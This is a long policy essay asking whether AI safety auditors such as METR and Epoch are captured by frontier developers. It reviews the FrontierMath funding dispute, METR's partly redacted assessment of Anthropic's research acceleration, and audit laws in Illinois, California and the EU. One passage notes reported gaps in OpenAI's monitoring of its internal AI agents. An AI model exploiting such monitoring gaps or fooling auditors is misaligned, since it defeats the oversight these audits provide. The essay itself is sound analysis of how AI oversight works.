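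The Forum can also act quickly. It published its letter on embedded evaluators six days after Amodei promised to admit them to Anthropic, while JTC 21 needed more than five years to get a quality management standard listed. However, a non-binding letter is much easier to agree on than a standard.

Without common standards, the client often helps to write the test. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says she works with clients to define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". This makes sense when a company wants to know whether its own product works, but a developer that helps choose the pass mark for a public safety audit has an interest in a low one. For these audits, it is better for auditors to write the standard in advance.

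Auditors who write standards may be stricter with developers than with themselves. More access improves their work and brings them more of it, whereas a limit on how many dangers they may miss could embarrass them. AEF-1 fits this pattern, since it asks about current jobs with a developer but not recent ones, and sets no acceptable error rates. Both gaps could be innocent, because the authors may have overlooked recent jobs, and nobody knows how to set good error rates for many of the tests. The next version will be better evidence of whether auditors are favoring themselves, because the authors now know about the missing employment question.

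Established auditors might also write rules that new competitors can't meet, such as requirements for expensive security. Some security rules are necessary, so it would be hard to tell whether a rule was meant to protect secrets or market share. The Forum could reduce both risks by giving votes to people who rely on audits but don't perform them, such as insurers and consumer groups, and by publishing the objections it rejects. This would slow the Forum somewhat, though probably not to the pace of JTC 21.

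### Catastrophes or everyday harms?

Kalkar and colleagues, who object that auditors neglect everyday harms in favour of catastrophic ones, also warn of "ideological capture" in their paper on independent verification organisations (IVOs), bodies that governments would license to check AI systems. They cite a concern from *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by staff at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, that evaluators and developers' employees move in the same circles and think alike about risk, which could produce a "monoculture".

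One of their examples is a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress. The government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of an AI-enabled disaster that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Software that unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants would not meet that threshold. But California's 2025 law on frontier AI already used similar figures, so the example is weak evidence that Anthropic invented a high threshold to suit itself.

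Whether this focus on rare disasters amounts to capture depends on whether it serves the developers. In one way it doesn't, since few findings could hurt a developer more than evidence that its model helps people make biological weapons. But a company might prefer that auditors look for rare disasters, which they usually won't find, rather than count the mistakes its product makes every day. Even if the focus comes from auditors' own convictions rather than from the industry, it could leave everyday harms unexamined.

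Defenders of the focus on catastrophic risk reply that catastrophes need attention in advance. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that auditors who wait for proof of misuse before testing for it will always be too late. They considered AI-enabled bioterrorism implausible at the time, but thought safeguards had to be in place before it became possible. Everyday harms, by contrast, produce complaints and lawsuits that regulators can learn from, and laws against discrimination already apply to hiring.

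This is a good reason to examine catastrophic risks early, but a weaker one for leaving everyday harms to the courts, because a rejected applicant may never learn that an AI system made the decision. Audits don't guarantee results either. A 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI hiring tools, but CDT reports that its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

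Existential risks and immediate harms also compete less for public attention than critics sometimes suggest. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this with more than 10,000 people in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about existential risks made people more worried about them, but no less worried about immediate harms. The experiments can't show that everyday harms get a fair share of auditors' time, which is more limited than people's capacity for worry. At least one frontier auditor, Transluce, has studied an everyday use by evaluating conversations about mental health.

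Kalkar and colleagues would have lawmakers decide which risks need independent checks, standards bodies decide how to test for them, and auditors do the testing. Their principle is that "those who set rules do not apply them". This would stop auditors from setting the agenda alone, but it might not widen the agenda, since Illinois legislators chose catastrophic risks when they required audits of large developers in July 2026. Separating these roles would also weaken one of the Forum's advantages, because most of the people who know most about testing frontier models do that testing themselves. They could advise a standards body without voting, much as some medical experts with conflicts of interest advise guideline panels.

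### A standards board and the history of accounting

Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI audit standards board that would keep revising auditing methods instead of issuing one fixed standard. They think fixed standards do harm because such standards go out of date and contradict one another, and nobody has the authority to withdraw them. A standard that suited ChatGPT at its release would have been badly inadequate by the end of 2023. A published test can also end up in a model's training data, and a numerical limit on risk encourages developers to get as close to it as they can.

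Developers, regulators, auditors and the public would all take part in a standards board. Manheim and colleagues warn that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, could otherwise keep the standards under industry control. A board could also help auditors negotiate with developers. Manheim and colleagues want confidentiality agreements between the two to be public, but observe that an auditor negotiating alone can hardly insist on this. If a board required it of every auditor, a developer couldn't avoid it by choosing a more obliging one.

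The proposal gives less detail on who would appoint the board and who could overrule it. American accountants have tried two arrangements. For most of the twentieth century, their own professional association wrote the standards for audits, and it sometimes corrected bad ones. In 1938, investigators discovered that about $19 million of the assets reported by McKesson & Robbins, a drug company, did not exist. Its auditors had not checked the stock in the warehouses, and professional custom did not require them to. The following year the profession told auditors to observe the counting of stock and to confirm with customers what they owed.

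A profession can improve its own standards, at least after a public scandal, but AI auditors may never face one. Self-regulation did not prevent the Enron scandal, however, and afterwards the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board took over writing audit standards for public companies. Exactly two of the board's five members must be or have been certified accountants, so the profession supplies expertise but does not hold a majority. The SEC must approve the board's standards.

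The PCAOB is good evidence that a public board can take over from a profession, but it doesn't show that such a board can keep up with AI. The PCAOB also remains exposed to the industry and to politics. Some of its staff leaked confidential lists of planned inspections to KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle SEC charges over the leaks and over its auditors' cheating on training exams. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the provision failed in the Senate.

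In 2003, the new board adopted the profession's existing standards as a temporary measure, because auditors needed rules to follow while it wrote its own. It did not replace some of the most basic ones until 2024. A public board for AI auditors would probably start the same way, and AEF-1 is the most likely text for it to adopt.

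## Have AI auditors already been captured?

No one seems to have published evidence that an AI auditor changed a finding to please a developer. That is only mildly reassuring, since a softened report is hard to tell from one that was mild from the start. People who suspect capture mainly cite auditors' ties to the industry, while those who doubt it point to critical reports that auditors have published.

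### The map of ties

Bak-Coleman's article of 28 November 2026 includes an interactive map of the links between AI companies, their investors, charitable foundations and the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. He sees a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the charitable money comes from effective altruists. He allows for a few exceptions among the Forum's members, such as the digital rights group CDT.

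He describes two careers in particular. Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a Forum member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. He also worked at a Georgetown University research centre with effective altruist funding, and ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity in the same movement. Rajiv Dattani, formerly METR's chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce.

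Bak-Coleman links to the organisations' own staff pages for both men, so these facts are easy to check. The map as a whole needs more caution because Bak-Coleman used AI extensively to build it, says it is far from exhaustive, and asks readers to report mistakes. It is worth checking the source for any particular link before relying on it, but a few errors would not change the overall pattern.

The ties also differ in what they suggest. Dattani's career connects two auditors, so it isn't evidence that a developer influences either one, but it would make Transluce's opinion of METR's work less independent than it might seem. Hedley's old job ties him to a developer, but in 2025 he helped lead a campaign against OpenAI's plan to restructure itself as a more conventional for-profit company. Career ties alone don't show whether a former employee is loyal or hostile to the developer.

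The funding could also bias auditors in either direction, because a donor who owns shares in an AI company may also fear AI and welcome an alarming report. Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. This would remove the donor's personal gain, but a foundation that holds AI shares still has more to give away when their value rises.

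Bak-Coleman's map is good evidence that the auditing community is small and closely connected to the industry. He doesn't claim to have found a distorted report. Showing capture would require evidence that these connections changed what auditors did.

### The FrontierMath episode

A dispute in January 2025 is closer to a case of capture, because it involved a developer's money, a contract that required secrecy and a test result that the developer advertised.

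In November 2024, Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that measures AI progress, launched FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. The best models could solve about 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. The same day, Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark to say that OpenAI had supported the work. The news spread only in January, when a contractor for Epoch wrote on an online forum that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems had not known of OpenAI's role.

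OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and Epoch was holding back some material for independent checks. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged that Epoch had made a mistake. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner.

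Epoch then published an account of which problems OpenAI owned and what OpenAI could see. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. That doesn't prove that OpenAI's figure was wrong, because Epoch used a different selection of problems, OpenAI may have let the model use more computing power, and the public release was not the version OpenAI had tested in December.

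No one has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch adjusted anything in its favour. Epoch also published a score 15 percentage points below the one OpenAI, its funder, had advertised, which a captured organisation would have had good reason to avoid. The secrecy was still a serious failure, because mathematicians contributed their work and readers judged o3's score without knowing who had paid for the test. An evaluator that follows AEF-1 would now have to disclose such funding.

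### Criticism from METR

The case against capture rests heavily on METR, which has publicly criticised Anthropic's safety arguments more than once. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of employees who used the models. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and badly framed questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim, but still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence, including its own tests.

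In October 2026, METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR's most important report so far, published on 5 November 2026, assesses how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's own research. Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment but received free tokens (units of model use), which it used mostly to analyse data.

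*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The conclusion applies to tasks with answers that a computer can grade. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

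| Basis of the estimate | Progress since October 2025, as a multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the second row better shows how much the answer depends on METR's choices. METR says the lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic understated its earlier scores, which would make later progress look faster, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

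METR guessed that AI had caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause, but the other evidence about causes was mixed. One Anthropic researcher said that AI had let people try far more ideas, another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the company's staff had no consensus. METR also found no shortage of data or computing power, or anything else, holding back Anthropic's progress.

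### Did Anthropic dislike the findings?

A critical report is good evidence of independence only if a captured auditor would have been unlikely to publish it. Suppose a reader thinks at first that an auditor is equally likely to be independent or captured. If an independent auditor would publish a certain finding 80% of the time and a captured one only 5% of the time, the report should raise her confidence in the auditor's independence to 94%:

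0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) ≈ 94%

But if the developer hardly minded the finding, a captured auditor might publish it 40% of the time, and her confidence should rise only to 67%.

METR's main estimate seems easy for Anthropic to accept. Amodei had already warned in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and White told the House of Commons committee that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, and news that its models were improving twice as fast as before would have pleased some investors, even though it would have worried people who fear AI.

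*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR criticised the public version of Anthropic's August risk report, saying that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

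METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the assessment, went further. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This finding is less welcome to Anthropic, because a company has some reason to be slow to notice that it has crossed a threshold it set itself.

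*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) was blunter than METR's review. Cotra notes that Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Anthropic had just told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thought it already had. She works at METR but was writing for herself and had not seen the unredacted assessment. METR was judging the models of July, while Cotra was judging the situation in October, so the difference in tone may not mean that METR's official text was softened.

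In its reviews of both the February and August reports, METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning or where it stood in relation to its threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. A critic could say that METR disputes everything except the conclusion whose rejection would hurt Anthropic. The simpler explanation is that the risk was low, and nothing in the two reviews rules that out. METR's independence will face a harder test when METR thinks a model is too dangerous and the developer doesn't.

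### What readers can believe about redacted findings

Anthropic's redactions to the assessment can be used to argue for or against capture. The company removed most of the best evidence, but an auditor under its control would be unlikely to open its report by complaining about the redactions. METR also acknowledged that criticising them could affect its future access to companies.

According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR lists these gaps in a table but says some are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. It told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

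Anthropic had said that embedding was meant to let evaluators share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". In this case, the public received the conclusions but only part of the evidence, and the amount of evidence varies from one conclusion to another.

| METR's conclusion | What the public can see | What readers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast | The analysis of benchmark scores | Most of the other evidence for the speed-up |
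| AI causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration | Some remarks by staff, and METR's statement that training compute isn't the cause | METR's main reasons, according to Cotra |
| No bottleneck is holding progress back | The conclusion | The analysis of bottlenecks |
| Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration | The public report and a few figures and phrases from the private one | The rest of the private report |

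Readers can reasonably believe that Anthropic's progress has sped up, since every published version of the benchmark analysis points that way, though one only barely. They also have good reason to think the speed-up is large, because people who saw more evidence thought so. The 80% figure deserves much less weight, because METR called it substantially uncertain and readers can't examine the reasoning behind it.

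Anthropic's agreement with METR adds only a little, because Anthropic supplied the data, and if the records were misleading, both could be wrong in the same way. METR's expectations are better evidence of good faith. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so it probably did not just find what it hoped to find. He would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, which seems right. He also inferred from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may well be true, but readers who make such inferences are giving METR credit for evidence they have not seen.

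Some readers have already relied heavily on these numbers. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's estimates of the acceleration and of AI's share in it, and concluded that AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast. The most bullish of them had previously seen a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. After METR's report, all of them expected such AI in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down.

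Errors can also grow as people build on an estimate. Cotra reasons that if overall progress has doubled, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. She then assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so AI must have multiplied researchers' labour by the square of that speed-up, a factor of four to nine. In her model, halving the algorithmic speed-up would cut the labour factor to a quarter. Cotra says that such estimates are rough, but neither she nor her readers can check the first figure against the redacted evidence.

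MPs may get to see the unredacted report. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied to White on 4 December that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material, but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for the report by 11 December.

### Why the record can't settle the question

Counting critical reports can rule out complete control by developers, but it can't show how many criticisms went unpublished. An auditor that finds ten serious problems and publishes five has the same public record as one that finds five and publishes them all.

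Softening a finding usually leaves no trace either. If Anthropic edited the draft of METR's summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, it could have changed anything from the punctuation to a conclusion. People who know of a suppressed finding might reveal it, but they could lose their jobs, as happened to the OpenAI researchers accused of leaking to METR.

METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report is a useful exception. METR published both its original review and a version updated for changes that Anthropic planned to make to the report. It explained the differences between the two and advised readers to use the original. If every auditor did this, outsiders could see how reviews changed after the developer had read them, though they still wouldn't see criticisms that an auditor decided not to write down.

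The November assessment contains another trace, probably the best public evidence of a developer limiting what an auditor examined. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The reason may have been innocent, such as a shortage of staff time, but METR could not answer a question that many people would like answered. The public knows about the dropped check because METR reported it, which shows that METR was still free to disclose the limits placed on its audit.

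Financial and career ties are easy to find, but they show only that someone had an opportunity to influence an auditor. METR disclosed that a team member who had been in talks with Anthropic about a job received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. This is how an honest organisation should handle such a conflict, but outsiders still cannot know whether the prospect of the job affected any of the person's choices before they declined it.

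The direction of a finding is not much help in judging whether an auditor has been captured, either. METR's high estimate of Anthropic's progress is what one would expect from an independent auditor if the acceleration is real, but also from an auditor eager to please donors who fear AI or one eager to impress a developer's investors.

An auditor can report on a company's internal research only if the company gives it access, and companies that expect bad results may be less willing to do so. The reports are therefore not a random sample, and good relations between METR and Anthropic are weak evidence of how a more reluctant developer would treat its auditors.

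### Evidence that would help

Researchers could compare auditors' findings by source of funding, as medical researchers have done with drug trials. If auditors funded by donations reported a serious concern in 50% of their evaluations, and auditors paid by developers did so in 30%, a study would need about 93 evaluations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The Belfer Center's collection of 449 reports suggests that there may soon be enough. The harder problem is that the two groups study different models and risks. Comparing several auditors' reports on the same model would be much more convincing.

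Blind re-evaluation would be better still. A second team could receive the evidence that METR saw, without METR's conclusions, and make its own estimate of the acceleration. This would take several teams, because METR's own staff disagreed and one team could easily arrive at 1.5 without anyone being biased. If independent teams repeatedly estimated less or more acceleration than METR did, the difference would need explaining. Anthropic would have to allow this. The unredacted report that Byrne requested would not be enough, since it would contain METR's analysis but not all of the data behind it.

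The unredacted report could answer the narrower question of whether Anthropic redacted only to protect secrets. Someone trusted by both sides could rate how commercially sensitive each removed passage was and how badly it reflected on the company. If Anthropic was only protecting secrets, it should have removed unflattering passages no more often than flattering ones of similar sensitivity.

Outsiders can make one check without anyone's permission. If Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, the models it releases over the next year or so should improve about as much as earlier ones did in two years. The check is imperfect, because the company may keep its best models private and many of the benchmarks are getting too easy to measure further progress. One wrong estimate wouldn't show that METR had been captured, since its estimate covered such a wide range. A long series of estimates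 that all erred in the direction developers preferred would be much harder to explain as chance.

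## What do the laws and pledges of 2026 require?

All the audits of developers' internal work described so far were voluntary. In the United States, this will start to change in 2028, when Illinois will begin requiring yearly independent audits of the largest developers. California has written rules for auditors but doesn't require any developer to hire one. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, relies on them to keep their word. The table compares these measures with the European Union's Digital Services Act, which already requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms.

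| | Is an audit compulsory? | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | What does independence rule out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028, for large frontier developers | The developer | Presumably the developer, since it hires the auditor | Financial dependence on frontier developers |
| California SB 813 | No | The company, if it wants an audit | The company may, at market rates | Pay tied to results; control by the company or dependence on it |
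| California AB 1405 | No | No rule | The company may pay a reasonable fee | Ties likely to impair judgement; auditing one's own work; some past and future jobs |
| White House Accord | Pledged, but not legally required | The developer | No rule reported | Not defined |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Yes, yearly, for the largest platforms and search engines | The platform | The platform | Pay tied to results; related consulting work; more than ten years with one client |

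Unlike the Gujarat experiment, these laws and pledges still let the audited company choose its auditor. They are mostly meant to make that auditor behave better.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. DLA Piper (2026) calls it the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. AI companies backed the bill, which passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). The companies may have expected the audits to cost them little, or wanted less careful competitors to face the same scrutiny.

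The audit requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, $3 million would be 0.6% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers far less. They will probably worry more about the embarrassment of a bad audit than about the fine.

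Each developer will hire its own auditor. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law names no authority to designate auditors, though it requires them to be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. Charging an ordinary audit fee presumably doesn't violate this requirement, because otherwise hardly anyone except a donor-funded auditor such as METR could do the work. It is less clear whether a firm that earned half its income from auditing one developer would qualify. Arthur Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron in that way.

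The auditor checks compliance, but the developer will have written much of what it must comply with. Developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A developer could therefore pass more easily with a vague framework than with precise promises. Publication reduces this problem a little, because outsiders can criticise a vague framework before an audit. An auditor under the Illinois law might also have to decide serious disputes about compliance. For example, METR thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

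The law's most useful feature may be its rules on access. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the law covers auditors' access and the retention and publication of results. The Coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the bill's wording, so it has reason to think well of the law. A legal right to see records would address auditors' dependence on developers for access, which donations can't remove. An auditor with that right would have less to fear from a developer that disliked its last report, although the developer could still hire someone else the following year.

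### California regulates the auditors

California's governor approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency must work out by 1 January 2028 how to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs). Developers don't have to use an IVO, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

A developer might still want an audit, preferably a favourable one, because if someone sues it over harm caused by a model, a court can treat an audit that followed the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. The state would rely on its power to suspend or remove an IVO to stop developers from seeking out lenient auditors. The grounds it must consider include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and poor cybersecurity.

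Each IVO must also report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any change in its funding that affects its independence. Over several years, these reports could help outsiders notice gradual changes in standards.

Industry is guaranteed a part in writing the criteria, because the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Consumer and labour organisations appear only on a list of people to consult "as appropriate", so the agency may well invite them but doesn't have to.

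AB 1405 has stricter rules on independence. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering with the state. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes these rules:

- An auditor can't take the job if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee is not enough by itself to break this rule.
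- It can't audit a system or process that it designed, built or ran for the company.
- People working on the audit can't seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company until their part in it is over.
- The auditor can't assign anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit.

The rules on jobs would fill the clearest gap in AEF-1's checklist. During a covered audit, they would forbid job discussions like those between Anthropic and one of METR's evaluators. Accenture might have trouble meeting the rule on business ties because it has a joint business group with Anthropic.

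Legislators weakened the rules on auditors working for the companies they audit before passing them. An earlier draft barred an auditor from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law lets an evaluator apply for one immediately. The draft also disqualified any auditor the company had employed in the previous year, while the final version covers only individuals whose old job involved the subject of the audit. This second change is easier to defend, since a former developer employee who worked on something unrelated may have badly needed expertise and no past decisions to protect.

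A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon may not count, and much of what embedded evaluators do may not either. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of the independence rules. This spares them duplicate paperwork, but those standards come from financial auditing, and nobody knows yet how well they suit AI.

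The auditor must report the limits of its work, including gaps in evidence or access, but the law requires it to give this report only to the audited company. The public will be able to read the auditor's registration, which must explain the basis for any claims about how accurate, reliable or valid its methods are. This comes closer than AEF-1 to requiring an estimate of how many dangers an auditor is likely to miss. However, the requirement doesn't apply to auditors that make no such claims, and those that do may redact trade secrets.

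### Pilots, studies and federal bills

In May 2026, Connecticut passed HB 5222, which sets up a voluntary pilot. Its Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against state standards. According to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that pass can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Since the state approves the auditors and caps their number, a developer looking for a lenient one would have at most five to choose from.

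Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April, directs a state commission to study IVOs but doesn't require any audits. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. In Ohio, a bill introduced in December 2025 would let the attorney general license IVOs and revoke their licences if their methods become obsolete. This provision is unusual but sensible, because an independent AI auditor can still use tests that no longer detect anything.

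Two proposals in Congress go further than any state law. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed through the Commerce Department. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop methods and standards. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as introduced. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

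The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is at an even earlier stage: two members of the House released it as a discussion draft in June. It also proposes twice-yearly audits by IVOs that the Center would license. It would override some state AI laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct.

That protection would keep developers from using the threat of a lawsuit to intimidate an auditor with bad news. But it would also prevent people harmed by a model from suing an auditor that had carelessly cleared it, so an auditor would risk less by softening a report. If Congress removes most of the lawsuits, the licensing body will have to impose most of the penalties.

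The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) cautions that it is still very hard to construct tests that measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. Congress can order an audit every six months without settling either problem, which leaves the auditor to decide which risks to test for and how to measure them before it writes its report.

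### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the two-page accord on 29 September. Mascellino describes four layers of oversight that a company training or deploying frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
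- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company acts on them.

This arrangement resembles the way large companies oversee their accounts. The board committee is a good idea because an auditor's warning is harder to ignore if it goes straight to directors who don't run the company day to day. But under the accord, the external auditor assesses the controls, a narrower task than judging whether the model is safe.

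The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

Professional auditors soon complained that the accord had no rules for auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomed the commitment to outside assessment but objected that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise through audits of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to a narrow assessment of them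 and issues a favourable report. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of auditors' work.

Desai discloses that she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. Another auditor's commentary, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), is also open about the commercial stakes. According to its summary, a credible market protects the public and also protects auditors who do the work properly from being "undercut by those who don't." Both auditors would benefit from rules that established firms already meet, and accreditation requirements could exclude a small nonprofit that knows far more about frontier models.

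Still, the criticism about missing definitions is correct. OpenAI's claim that its embedding programme fulfils the accord would be hard to disprove, because the accord provides no test for this. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published 11 days before the signing, set out conditions that the accord could have included.

### Europe's rules for auditors

The EU's Digital Services Act, which became law in 2022, covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It doesn't regulate frontier models as such, but its rules for auditors are more detailed than those in most AI laws. Under Article 37, each platform must have an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor must not have:

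- sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards;
- audited the platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row;
- agreed to a fee that depends on the result.

The auditor also needs proven expertise, objectivity and professional ethics. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, answer its questions and not unduly influence it. If the audit is not entirely positive, the platform has a month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so.

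These rules mainly restrict what an auditing firm may sell before and after an audit, whereas AB 1405 restricts individual evaluators' past employment. A rule like Article 37's might even allow Accenture's work promoting Claude, because that work isn't obviously related to the safety matters Accenture evaluates.

The Act is also stricter about redactions than Anthropic's agreement with METR. A platform may remove confidential information from the published audit, but it must send the complete version to the European Commission and its national regulator and explain the removals. When a House of Commons committee asked for METR's unredacted assessment, Anthropic could decline. Under the European rule, a regulator that can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover would already have had a copy.

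For frontier models, the EU relies on a code of practice published in July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. Signatories whose models could pose systemic risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, agree to test those models and to have qualified independent external evaluators test them too.

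Under the code's two main exceptions, a developer can skip the external test if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is realistic because there are so few evaluators, but it gives developers some reason not to search very hard.

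The code also protects outsiders who test models after release. Signatories promise to give suitable evaluators free access and not to retaliate legally against those who test and publish responsibly. These evaluators depend less on a developer's goodwill, but the promises don't let them inspect models that the company keeps for internal use.

### What happened when audits became compulsory

The Digital Services Act is a detailed law, but it leaves much to the auditor's judgment. It requires platforms to assess and reduce broad risks, including harm to children and to public debate, but sets no numerical limit on how much risk may remain. Large accounting firms carried out most of the first audits, whose results platforms published from late 2024. Each auditor had to decide what counted as adequate, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same platform while both complying with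 Article 37.

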